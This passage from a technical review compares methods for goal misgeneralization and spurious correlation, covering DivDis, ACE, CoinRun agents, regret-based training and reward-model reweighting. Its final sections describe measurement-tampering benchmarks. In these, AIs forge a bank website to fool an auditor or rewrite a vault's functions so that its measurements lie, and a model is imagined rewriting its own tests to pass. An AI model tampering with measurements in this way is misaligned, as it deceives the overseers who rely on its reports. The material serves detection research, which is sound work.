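Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own method, then unpublished, and with a variant for low mix rates. The best results were 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 90.3% from 0 to 30%. That average is impressive because it includes a mix rate of 0, where the unlabelled pictures contain no mismatches to learn from. But DivDis works best near 50%, outside the range the benchmark scored, so the benchmark suited the company's method better than DivDis.

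One reader thought the task was a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by appearance and use the labels to recognise the two familiar groups. The two ways of dividing the other two groups between "happy" and "sad" would then give the two classifiers. The reader didn't expect this method to win, but it shows how much it helps entrants to be told that there are exactly two features.

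Another reader asked what would stop someone from cutting each picture in half and training one classifier on the face and the other on the word. The answer was that this would be cheating, because it uses human knowledge of the features. The first reader pointed out that a safety product's customers would want its engineers to use such knowledge. The company replied that HappyFaces was a toy version of monitoring a system already in use, where features may splinter in ways its engineers did not expect.

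HappyFaces inspired a French competition, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023). Contestants received 20,000 labelled faces, with "old" written on the old people and "young" on the young people, and about 70,000 unlabelled faces with a mix rate of 50%. A practice version used hair colour instead of age. After training on part of the data, DivDis reached 97% accuracy on hair colour but only 64% on age. Reading the word alone would give 50%. The mix rate was ideal for DivDis, so the low score on age is probably because networks find it much harder to judge age than to read a word. The competition's page lists the winners but not their scores.

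The rules banned labelling by hand, but contestants could submit several answers, see which scored best, and so learn which feature the organisers had in mind. In a comment on EffiSciences' announcement, a reader asked whether picking out the parts of an existing network that respond to faces would count as labelling by hand. The question is fair because a network already trained on other pictures contains some of the missing information.

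### Early results for DivDis

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on more natural data in 2022. The pictures in the Waterbirds dataset were made by pasting water birds and land birds onto photographs of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. Lee and colleagues removed these to make the spurious correlation between bird and background complete, and used the unaltered validation pictures, without their labels, as target data.

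They altered two other collections in the same way. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes, such as wavy hair or lipstick. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictory pairs often contain words such as "never" and "nobody", so a classifier can do well by looking for them.

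The usual measure for such data is *worst-group accuracy*. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. A classifier that uses only the background can have good average accuracy and still misclassify nearly every land bird on water.

| Data | Intended feature | Coinciding feature | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
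|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | kind of bird | background | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 47.1 ± 8.9 | 82.4 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA | mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0 ± 5.8 | 59.3 ± 2.6 | 85.6 ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | attractive | smiling | 41.1 ± 2.6 | 61.3 ± 2.3 | 68.5 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9 ± 2.6 | 83.7 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA | heavy make-up | big lips | 23.0 ± 1.4 | 21.7 ± 1.5 | 73.5 ± 2.6 |
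| MultiNLI | contradiction | negative words | 22.8 ± 2.5 | 39.8 ± 1.4 | 71.5 ± 2.5 |

The numbers are worst-group accuracies in per cent, with the spread between repeated runs. DivDis scored highest everywhere except on wavy hair, where it did worse than ordinary training. Group DRO, an older method, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. It can't do that for groups that are missing from the training data, so Lee and colleagues expected it to fail here. Beating it is therefore only weak evidence for DivDis.

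On the altered Waterbirds and CelebA data, DivDis with four labelled target pictures did better than two methods that used 128 to train or retrain a single classifier. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on Waterbirds and used target labels to choose the better one, its worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, which suggests that choosing between classifiers helped very little unless training had made them different.

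Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the chest X-rays in which drains coincide with collapsed lungs. They measured how often a classifier gave a higher score to a random patient with a collapsed lung than to a random patient without one. For patients with no drain, this rate rose from 71.7% with ordinary training to 73.7% with DivDis, and for patients with a drain it fell from 90.4% to 90.2%. The improvement is small for a problem that researchers often use to motivate these methods. Exactly half of the unlabelled X-rays of collapsed lungs contained drains, and someone must already know about the drains to assemble such a sample.

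### ACE at five mix rates

The 2025 study by Daniels and colleagues is the most thorough comparison of ACE, DivDis and D-BAT. It used six datasets with complete spurious correlation:

- points in a plane, in four well-separated clusters
- handwritten digits joined to pictures of clothes
- handwritten digits joined to pictures of cars and trucks
- Waterbirds without the mismatched pictures
- CelebA with only blond women and dark-haired men in the source data, where hair colour was the intended feature
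- MultiNLI with two classes, contradictions that contain negative words and other pairs that don't

For each dataset, Daniels and colleagues made target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and ran every method three times with different random seeds. They ran ACE with assumed mix rates of 0.1 (ACE 0.1) and 0.5 (ACE 0.5). The main score was accuracy on both concepts together, compared with ordinary training.

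They used the correct test answers to decide which classifier to match with which concept. The scores therefore measure whether the pair included a good classifier for each concept. A developer would still have to find out which classifier matched which concept, though if both were good, this might take only one or two labels.

ACE did best when its assumed mix rate was close to the true one without exceeding it. At a true mix rate of 0.1, ACE 0.1 beat every other method, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. ACE 0.5 was the best method at true rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected in theory from their loss functions.

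In worst-group accuracy, ACE 0.5 roughly matched or beat the other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI across all mix rates, including the low ones where its assumed rate was too high. Overestimating the rate may therefore do less damage on realistic data than the overall averages suggest, at least for the intended concept.

Some choices in the study helped ACE. The version of ACE that selects equal numbers of pictures for each direction of disagreement worked better on the three balanced datasets, and the version without that restriction worked better on the other three. Daniels and colleagues used the better version for each dataset in their main results, and a developer would need some idea of a dataset's balance to do the same. D-BAT was at a disadvantage because it trains its two networks in turn, and each got half the batch size and half the training time.

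D-BAT's first network tends to learn a blend of the two concepts when neither is much easier to learn than the other, and its second network then learns to contradict the blend. Daniels and colleagues think this is why D-BAT's typical score was low at every mix rate.

Daniels and colleagues also disagree with the DivDis paper about how to tune these methods. Lee and colleagues had found that a developer could choose good settings for DivDis from its accuracy on labelled source data. Their evidence came from the original Waterbirds and CelebA, where some labelled pictures break the correlation. When the correlation was complete, Daniels and colleagues found that the loss on source data barely predicted how well DivDis would do on the target data, and for ACE a lower source loss tended to go with worse results. ACE's total loss, which includes the unlabelled target data, predicted its test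 accuracy almost perfectly. This is a considerable practical advantage, because a developer who has no target labels can still tune ACE.

### The original Waterbirds pictures

Complete spurious correlation is an extreme case, so Daniels and colleagues also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds data, with the 240 mismatched training pictures left in. They again used the correct answers to match classifiers to concepts. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

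| Method | Bird, worst group | Bird, average | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis differ by 3.2 points in worst-group accuracy, but this is smaller than the spread of the DivDis runs, so it doesn't show that ACE is better at recognising birds. ACE has a clear advantage in the background column because its second classifier learned to recognise backgrounds, while the second DivDis classifier learned something that only partly matched them. A recognisable second concept is useful to someone who wants to know what the alternatives are.

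Daniels and colleagues then gave the second classifier the true background labels during training. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, which supports their explanation that its first network had learned a blend.

These figures are not the highest reported for Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues had reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% for DivDis on the same data, and 85.6% when they chose its settings by worst-group accuracy. An older method called JTT, which trains a network once and then again with extra weight on its mistakes, reached 86.7% with settings chosen the same way. On the original CelebA data, JTT scored 81.1% and DivDis 55.0%. All these DivDis and JTT results relied on labelled target data for tuning, while Daniels and colleagues used none, so the comparison doesn't show that ACE is a worse method. But the results do show that when some labelled examples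 break the correlation, methods that make good use of those examples can compete with diversification or beat it.

### Sensitivity to the data and the network

Benoit and colleagues had already found in 2023 that the success of DivDis and D-BAT depended heavily on the circumstances. They always used the correct answers to select the best classifier, so their results concern the first stage, generating candidates. On the pictures that join digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from the rate at which each method works best.

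The choice of network mattered nearly as much. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with several network designs and kinds of earlier training, on the altered Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 everyday objects. For Office-Home, they trained on product photographs and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. The second-best network scored between 10 and 20 points lower than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. The network with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, did significantly worse than the best choice in every case.

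Training more classifiers didn't close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with two, three, four or five classifiers. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and its performance dropped with 64 classifiers.

This finding may apply mainly to data in which two features coincide. Lee and colleagues had tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an animal or vehicle. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. On the photographs, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, while guessing would give 50% and a network with the right labels could reach 68.7%. DivDis therefore left the hardest feature almost undiscovered, even with as many heads as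 features.

Benoit and colleagues also showed that the best network depends on the unlabelled data. They trained D-BAT on the small photographs for which a fully connected network favours one spurious rule and ResNet-18, a network designed for images, favours another. They prepared two sets of unlabelled pictures. In each set, the intended rule always contradicted one of the spurious rules and was unrelated to the other.

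| The intended rule always contradicts | Plain network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| the rule that the plain network favours | 89.2 ± 0.8 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |
| the rule that ResNet-18 favours | 55.4 ± 0.3 | 77.0 ± 0.7 |

The numbers are test accuracies in per cent, and guessing would give about 50. Each network succeeded when the unlabelled pictures contradicted the mistake it tended to make, and scored close to chance when they contradicted the other network's mistake. Benoit and colleagues built these data to produce the effect, so the table doesn't show how often it occurs naturally. But a developer can't assume that a network that works well with one set of unlabelled pictures will work well with another.

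ACE partly solves the problem with mix rates, because it needs only a lower limit for the rate. But the limit should be fairly close to the true rate, since ACE 0.1 became less accurate as the true rate rose. Daniels and colleagues call this one of two fundamental limitations. Their method of estimating the limit from changes in the loss gave a very strong signal on the artificial pictures but only a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA, and it takes many training runs.

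The other limitation they name is that the two heads can learn to disagree about something irrelevant. They suggest, but haven't tested, adding a penalty that makes the network represent source and target pictures in similar ways, so that the heads can't use the difference between the two sets.

The experiments also did not test how much ACE depends on the network. They used ResNet-50 for all the photographs and BERT for text, with two heads throughout. ACE amplifies small differences that arise early in training, and these depend on what is easy for the network to learn. ACE probably has the problem that Benoit and colleagues found, but only an experiment with several networks could settle this.

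### Larger datasets and recent work

The tests described so far have two classes or a few dozen. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) uses ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training pictures. At that scale it isn't clear what target data to collect, since nobody has a list of all the features that coincide, so the method uses no separate target data. Instead, it finds training pictures that the networks get wrong and trains the networks to disagree more strongly on those, using a version of D-BAT's loss. To save computation, it compares one random pair of networks at a time and retrains only their last two layers.

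The researchers tested the networks on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five networks' averaged predictions and of the best single network, which the researchers chose using the correct answers.

| Method | ImageNet-A, averaged | ImageNet-R, averaged | ImageNet-A, best single | ImageNet-R, best single |
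|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 37.9 | 44.7 | 37.9 | 44.7 |
| Five ordinary networks | 39.9 | 46.3 | 37.9 | 44.9 |
| DivDis | 36.3 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |
| D-BAT's loss | 37.8 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 44.3 |
| Scalable diversification | 43.0 | 48.7 | 38.3 | 45.3 |

With 50 networks, the new method's averaged accuracy rose to 50.6% on ImageNet-A and 53.8% on ImageNet-R, but fell from about 85% to 83.6% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The best single network barely improved, at 39.0% and 45.8%, so the benefit came from combining many different answers. Concept extrapolation, however, needs an individual classifier that has learned the intended concept, and here the new method did about as well as ordinary networks trained under varied settings.

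DivDis and D-BAT's loss did worse than one ordinary network in the best-single columns, even on ImageNet-R, whose unlabeled pictures they had used in training. This may be partly because Rubinstein and colleagues trained the D-BAT networks all at once, which Daniels and colleagues say makes D-BAT unstable. Still, this suggests that success on two-class problems doesn't automatically carry over to larger ones.

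Later theory confirms that the variety of the data matters a lot. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies methods that take labelled data from several settings and look for features whose link with the label is the same in every setting. If the settings don't differ in how they affect the spurious correlation, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right features. A few very different settings can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, there are worst cases where the available data is enough to solve the problem but no algorithm can solve it in a practical amount of time.

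Another recent approach trains a single classifier to cope with a range of possible target distributions. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports tests with labelled data from several sources and very few unlabelled target pictures. On the target data, the method was more accurate than ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on coloured handwritten digits. The training data differ too much from those in the ACE study for a direct comparison. A single classifier also doesn't show the developer a second interpretation of the labels, which was the purpose of HappyFaces.

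The 2025 ACE results still appear to be the best for complete spurious correlation on the six datasets that Daniels and colleagues used. No independent group appears to have replicated them, and no common ranking includes both ACE and the methods of 2026.

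## The CoinRun experiment

In 2023 Aligned AI tested whether ACE could correct an agent's goal in CoinRun, the platform game in which agents run to the end of the level and miss the coin if it has been moved.

### Two rewards that agree in training

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program can generate as many levels as the researchers want. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and moving monsters in between. The level ends when the character dies in a collision, gets the coin, or reaches 1,000 time steps. Only the coin gives a reward. With enough levels and training time, agents learned to play almost perfectly.

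Let $R$ be a reward for getting the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the original game, the character can't do one without the other, so every run earns the same reward under both. In Armstrong's terms, both are refactorings of the training reward. "Go right" is also easier to learn, because an agent can follow it without recognising a coin.

Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing policies. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels, $\mathcal{E}'$ the new levels, and $\pi^R$ a policy that maximises $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is a reward $R'$ such that

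$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}\quad\text{and}\quad\pi|_{\mathcal{E}'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

The agent behaves in both settings as if it maximises $R'$, but this looks the same as maximising $R$ only in training.

An agent can also fail because it is incompetent. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, the 2022 version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is pursuing some goal from a list, or it is only reacting to whatever is in front of it. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation fits its path better, it has misgeneralized its goal. When the researchers moved the target on a simple grid and the agent still went to the old position, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was 0.9999.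 When they changed the starting point and the agent mostly wandered at random, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, so the evidence from CoinRun comes from observing how the agents behave rather than from this test.

### What the first agents learned

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of that study, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels prevented most cases of agents running past a displaced coin.

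The agents Koch and colleagues studied had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate rose near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor passed through in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to assign high value to the wall, so "reach the right-hand end" is only an approximate description of what the agent learned.

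Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their standard agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which is good evidence that it had been hitting coins by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. The failure is therefore easy to prevent if developers know about it and can reward the agent in suitable levels. Aligned AI attempted the harder task of correcting the goal without reward from the new levels.

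### The 2023 experiment

Armstrong and colleagues first trained a standard agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, again for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. They tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. For comparison, they tested a fixed policy that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

The ACE agent went through several further steps:

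1. It explored 50 levels with displaced coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward there.
2. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training. Each example combined the last two images, which show movement, with a grey bar whose shade indicated the agent's action.
3. ACE produced two candidate rewards. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end, and the other for getting the coin.
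4. A person could look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the image that showed the intended goal. This choice between two options is one bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in levels with displaced coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates.

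| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper describes the result as a "more than four-fold improvement" because 16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63. The ACE agent collected about 1.2 times as many coins as the standard agent and missed 31% fewer.

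Subtracting the fixed policy's score is reasonable, since a character that only runs right bumps into more than half the coins. But the ratio depends heavily on that score, because the standard agent did only slightly better. If the fixed policy had got 50% of the coins, the improvement would have been 2.4-fold, and if it had got 57%, almost seven-fold. The difference of 12.57 points between the ACE agent and the standard agent doesn't depend on the fixed policy.

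The prudent agent accounted for 6.29 points, about half of that difference, without the human choice. This is the best evidence in the paper that ACE found something useful by itself. Averaging the two rewards may also have held the prudent agent back. Under CoinRun's original rules, getting the coin ends the level, so an agent that wants both rewards should go to the right-hand end first and then come back for the coin. That detour takes time and exposes it to more monsters.

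### Did ACE solve the problem?

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* best supports the "solving" in its title with the ACE agent's behaviour in individual levels. In one level, both the standard agent and the ACE agent jump over the coin and reach the right-hand wall. The standard agent keeps jumping against the wall, while the ACE agent turns round and gets the coin. In another, the coin lies just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stays on the left, while the ACE agent goes straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters can reach it. An agent that had only become better at running right would not turn round, so ACE had changed the agent's goal at least in part.

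But the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of the levels. Some of these failures may have come from poor play, but the paper does not report how many. It also does not include an agent trained with randomly placed coins and real rewards, which would show what score was achievable. That score is probably well above 72%, because agents can learn to play the original game almost perfectly and Koch and colleagues kept the displaced coins within reach.

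The ACE agent also had more practice than the standard agent, and got it in the same kind of level as the test. A fair control would be a standard agent that trains for another 100,000 steps in those levels with "go right" as its reward. The paper reports no such control. The extra training was only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps, so practice seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it may explain part of it.

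With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between the levels would change each score by only a few tenths of a point. Differences between training runs could change it much more. The paper gives one score per agent and doesn't report how scores varied across runs, while Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs.

The developers also knew which ambiguity they were looking for. ACE produced two candidates, the number that suited this game, and exploring to the right took the agent past many of the coins. A person then chose between the candidates, which supplied information that the training data did not contain. Armstrong's theory implies that someone has to supply this information, so the need for it does not count against the method, but the 71.70% is the joint result of an agent and a person. The paper leaves it to later work to have the agent make the choice itself.

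The scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the standard agent differs considerably from the original study's. One of the original researchers told them that the earlier study used a different baseline but that the new scoring was reasonable. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment while ACE was proprietary, and no independent group appears to have replicated it since Daniels and colleagues published the method.

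### The press coverage

Aligned AI's press release made stronger claims than the paper. The company said that it was the first to "surpass" the CoinRun benchmark, which has no pass mark, and that its AI had worked out that it should go for the coin "just as a human would". Gorman called the result "a seismic shift for countless industries". The company correctly stated that the agent received no new reward information, but did not mention that a person had chosen between the two goals.

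Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, was more careful and noted that the method still had to prove itself in the real world. The article compared 72% with 59%, which gives a better idea of the gain than "four-fold" does. But it described the baseline as an agent "just performing random actions", although every action in the fixed policy moved the character to the right. It also reported that ACE tests its two hypotheses against the new data until it finds the right one, whereas in the paper, unlabelled levels help to generate the hypotheses and a person chooses between them.

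Armstrong told Kahn that the team had seen good progress with half of the 50 exploratory levels. The company hoped to eventually need none, so that an agent would recognise the ambiguity the first time it saw a displaced coin.

### Asking an expert for help

An agent could also keep its faulty goal and hand control to someone else when a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Their standard agent could ask an expert agent, which had trained with randomly placed coins, to choose its next action.

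In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. With every method in this group, it got more coins than it did alone, even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Methods in which the agent asked when it saw unusual images worked somewhat better. Asking at random times worked about as well as the best of these methods and clearly better than asking when unsure.

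To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask for help, using the levels with displaced coins. The first received the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second received only the standard agent's internal representation of the images. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers concluded that the standard agent probably did not represent the coin at all.

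If so, an agent cannot always detect a splintered goal by examining its own uncertainty, because training may have discarded the feature that matters. Comparing images of the game may have helped ACE, because it did not have to rely on what the agent had learned to represent. The two programs also got more coins than the expert did alone, so even an agent trained with randomly placed coins doesn't necessarily reach the highest possible score.

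### Training on the levels with the most regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers cases where a few training levels do separate the intended goal from its substitute. In its main example, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese, which is almost always in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of the levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.99 on average, only 0.01 less than the maximum, so ordinary training may settle on that behavior.

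Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between what an agent earns in a level and what the best policy could earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. For the mouse that always runs to the corner, regret is 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses mazes with displaced cheese.

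Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this. First, training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the share of levels that separate the goals is at most $\varepsilon$. Second, if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, the agent's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. An agent that can see the level could in principle play each one perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and the trained agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.

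They tested the idea in three small maze games, though not in CoinRun. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were like this, and some needed even fewer. The best method could edit levels and had access to the highest possible score in each. It worked in all three games at every share above zero they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

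When the method had to estimate the highest score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The methods also failed when no training level separated the goals and the edits could not create such a level.

Regret-based training needs a reliable reward in the levels where the goals conflict. ACE had no such reward and needed a human choice to settle the conflict. Regret-based training therefore suits developers who can already score the unusual cases but don't know where to find them. Finding those cases doesn't tell developers whether to reward the mouse for reaching the cheese or the corner.

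### How earlier goals persist

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goals agents will pursue in new settings. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them with one target and then another. Afterwards, they had each agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

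The agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. An agent in the original study by Koch and colleagues instead favoured colour, choosing a yellow star over a red gem after training on a yellow gem. Developers therefore can't assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target did not have. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second target's new features. This could be a problem for any method that corrects a goal by retraining, including ACE. ACE's agent had learned to go right long before the 100,000 steps with the coin as its goal, and that habit may explain some of the coins it still missed.

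## Results on language models

A language model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests could rewrite the tests, just as the system in an earlier example could tamper with its carbon dioxide sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets for comparing ways to detect such behaviour.

Each example describes some actions and includes several yes-or-no measurements of whether they had a good outcome. In the *trusted* part, the actions are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and the measurements are always right. In the *untrusted* part, the measurements sometimes all report a good outcome that did not happen, which is a *fake positive*. A *real positive* is a good outcome that every measurement reports. A model first learns to predict the measurements from the text. Researchers then try to turn it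 into a classifier that separates real positives from fake ones, without labels for either.

This is a case of complete spurious correlation, because "the outcome was good" and "every measurement indicates a good outcome" are either both true or both false in every trusted example.

### Diamonds and stories

In the Diamond in a Vault dataset, each example is a short Python program. The vault is a list that contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each carry out a few actions on the vault. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its description in words. In one fake positive, the protector adds a hard rock and rewrites the vault's functions so that they always report the right shine and description. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000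 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives.

Generated Stories consists of stories written by GPT-4 in which an AI receives a profit target and a deadline and explains its plan. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. GPT-4 also judged whether the account would really contain the money. In one fake positive, the AI plans to forge the bank's website and send the auditor there. Other stories describe AIs that make money by hacking or forgery, so a classifier can't succeed just by looking for dishonesty. Of the 3,825 training stories, 13% are fake positives.

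The measure of a detection method is its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the classifier gives a random real positive a higher score than a random fake one. If two real positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two fake ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so developers cannot use it to choose the score that should trigger an alarm.

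### ACE on the tampering data

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on both collections, with a 350-million-parameter model for the programs and a 1-billion-parameter model for the stories. They averaged the results over eight random seeds. The trusted examples served as labelled source data and the untrusted ones as unlabelled target data. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. The researchers set ACE's assumed mix rate to 0.1, which favoured ACE because it matched the true rate.

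*Probing for evidence of tamper*, a method Roger and colleagues had introduced, performed best on both collections, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. It trains a simple classifier on a model's internal representations to recognise untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other, since a mixture of positive and negative results may come from a failed attempt at tampering.

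ACE came within 0.01 of that score on the diamonds. On the stories it scored lower than probing but clearly beat both baselines, which were a classifier trained only on trusted examples and a model's prediction that all the measurements would be positive. DivDis also beat the baselines on both collections but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

ACE did this without the untrusted measurements that probing needs. Daniels and colleagues suggest it could therefore help against an agent skilled enough to leave no failed attempts behind. The other two collections would have been a good test of this, because Roger and colleagues say they contain no strong evidence of failed tampering. The task in one of them is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is actually correct, which is the closest of the four tasks to a practical problem. On that task, no method in the 2023 study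 came near the score of a model trained on the true labels.

ACE also relied on an assumption by Daniels and colleagues that tampering never accompanies a good outcome. The two concepts could therefore disagree only when the measurements were positive and the outcome was bad, so they trained the heads to disagree only in that direction. They could then identify the intended head as the one that answered "no" when the heads disagreed. The method needed no labels for untrusted examples, but the developers had supplied the information that such labels would otherwise provide.

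The assumption is stronger than the method needs. In some of the diamond training programs, an action tampers with a measurement but the diamond stays in the vault. Both concepts give "yes" for these programs, so they don't conflict with ACE's loss. A real exception would be a good outcome with a negative measurement. Some stories may contain one, because a character tries to make the AI look unsuccessful whether or not it has reached its target.

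The scores may also be sensitive to small details of training. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for probing, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that random starting points and the order of the data explain most of the difference between the two sets of scores. Such minor causes would have had a large effect on the stories, where the score changed by 0.10, so the ranking there needs replication. The tampering was artificial, since the researchers wrote the actions or had GPT-4 invent them, and no agent had learned to tamper for reward.

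### Reweighting a reward model

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. Those choices may fit several ideas of what makes an answer good. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, HyRe, that gives a reward model 100 heads and uses a few new labels to decide how much each should count. HyRe is based on DivDis, which two of the researchers helped develop. The paper does not cite Armstrong.

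Nobody names the candidate interpretations in advance. All the heads learn from the same preference data, without target data or a loss that rewards disagreement. To keep them from becoming identical, the researchers add the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head. If head $k$ makes $L_k$ mistakes on the new labelled examples, its weight is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}.$$

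A head with no mistakes therefore counts about 7.4 times as much as one with two. The main test was RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the number of labels for each kind of question.

| Version | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
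| 100 heads with equal weights | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe with 1 label | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe with 5 labels | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HyRe with 10 labels | 89.7 | 95.0 |
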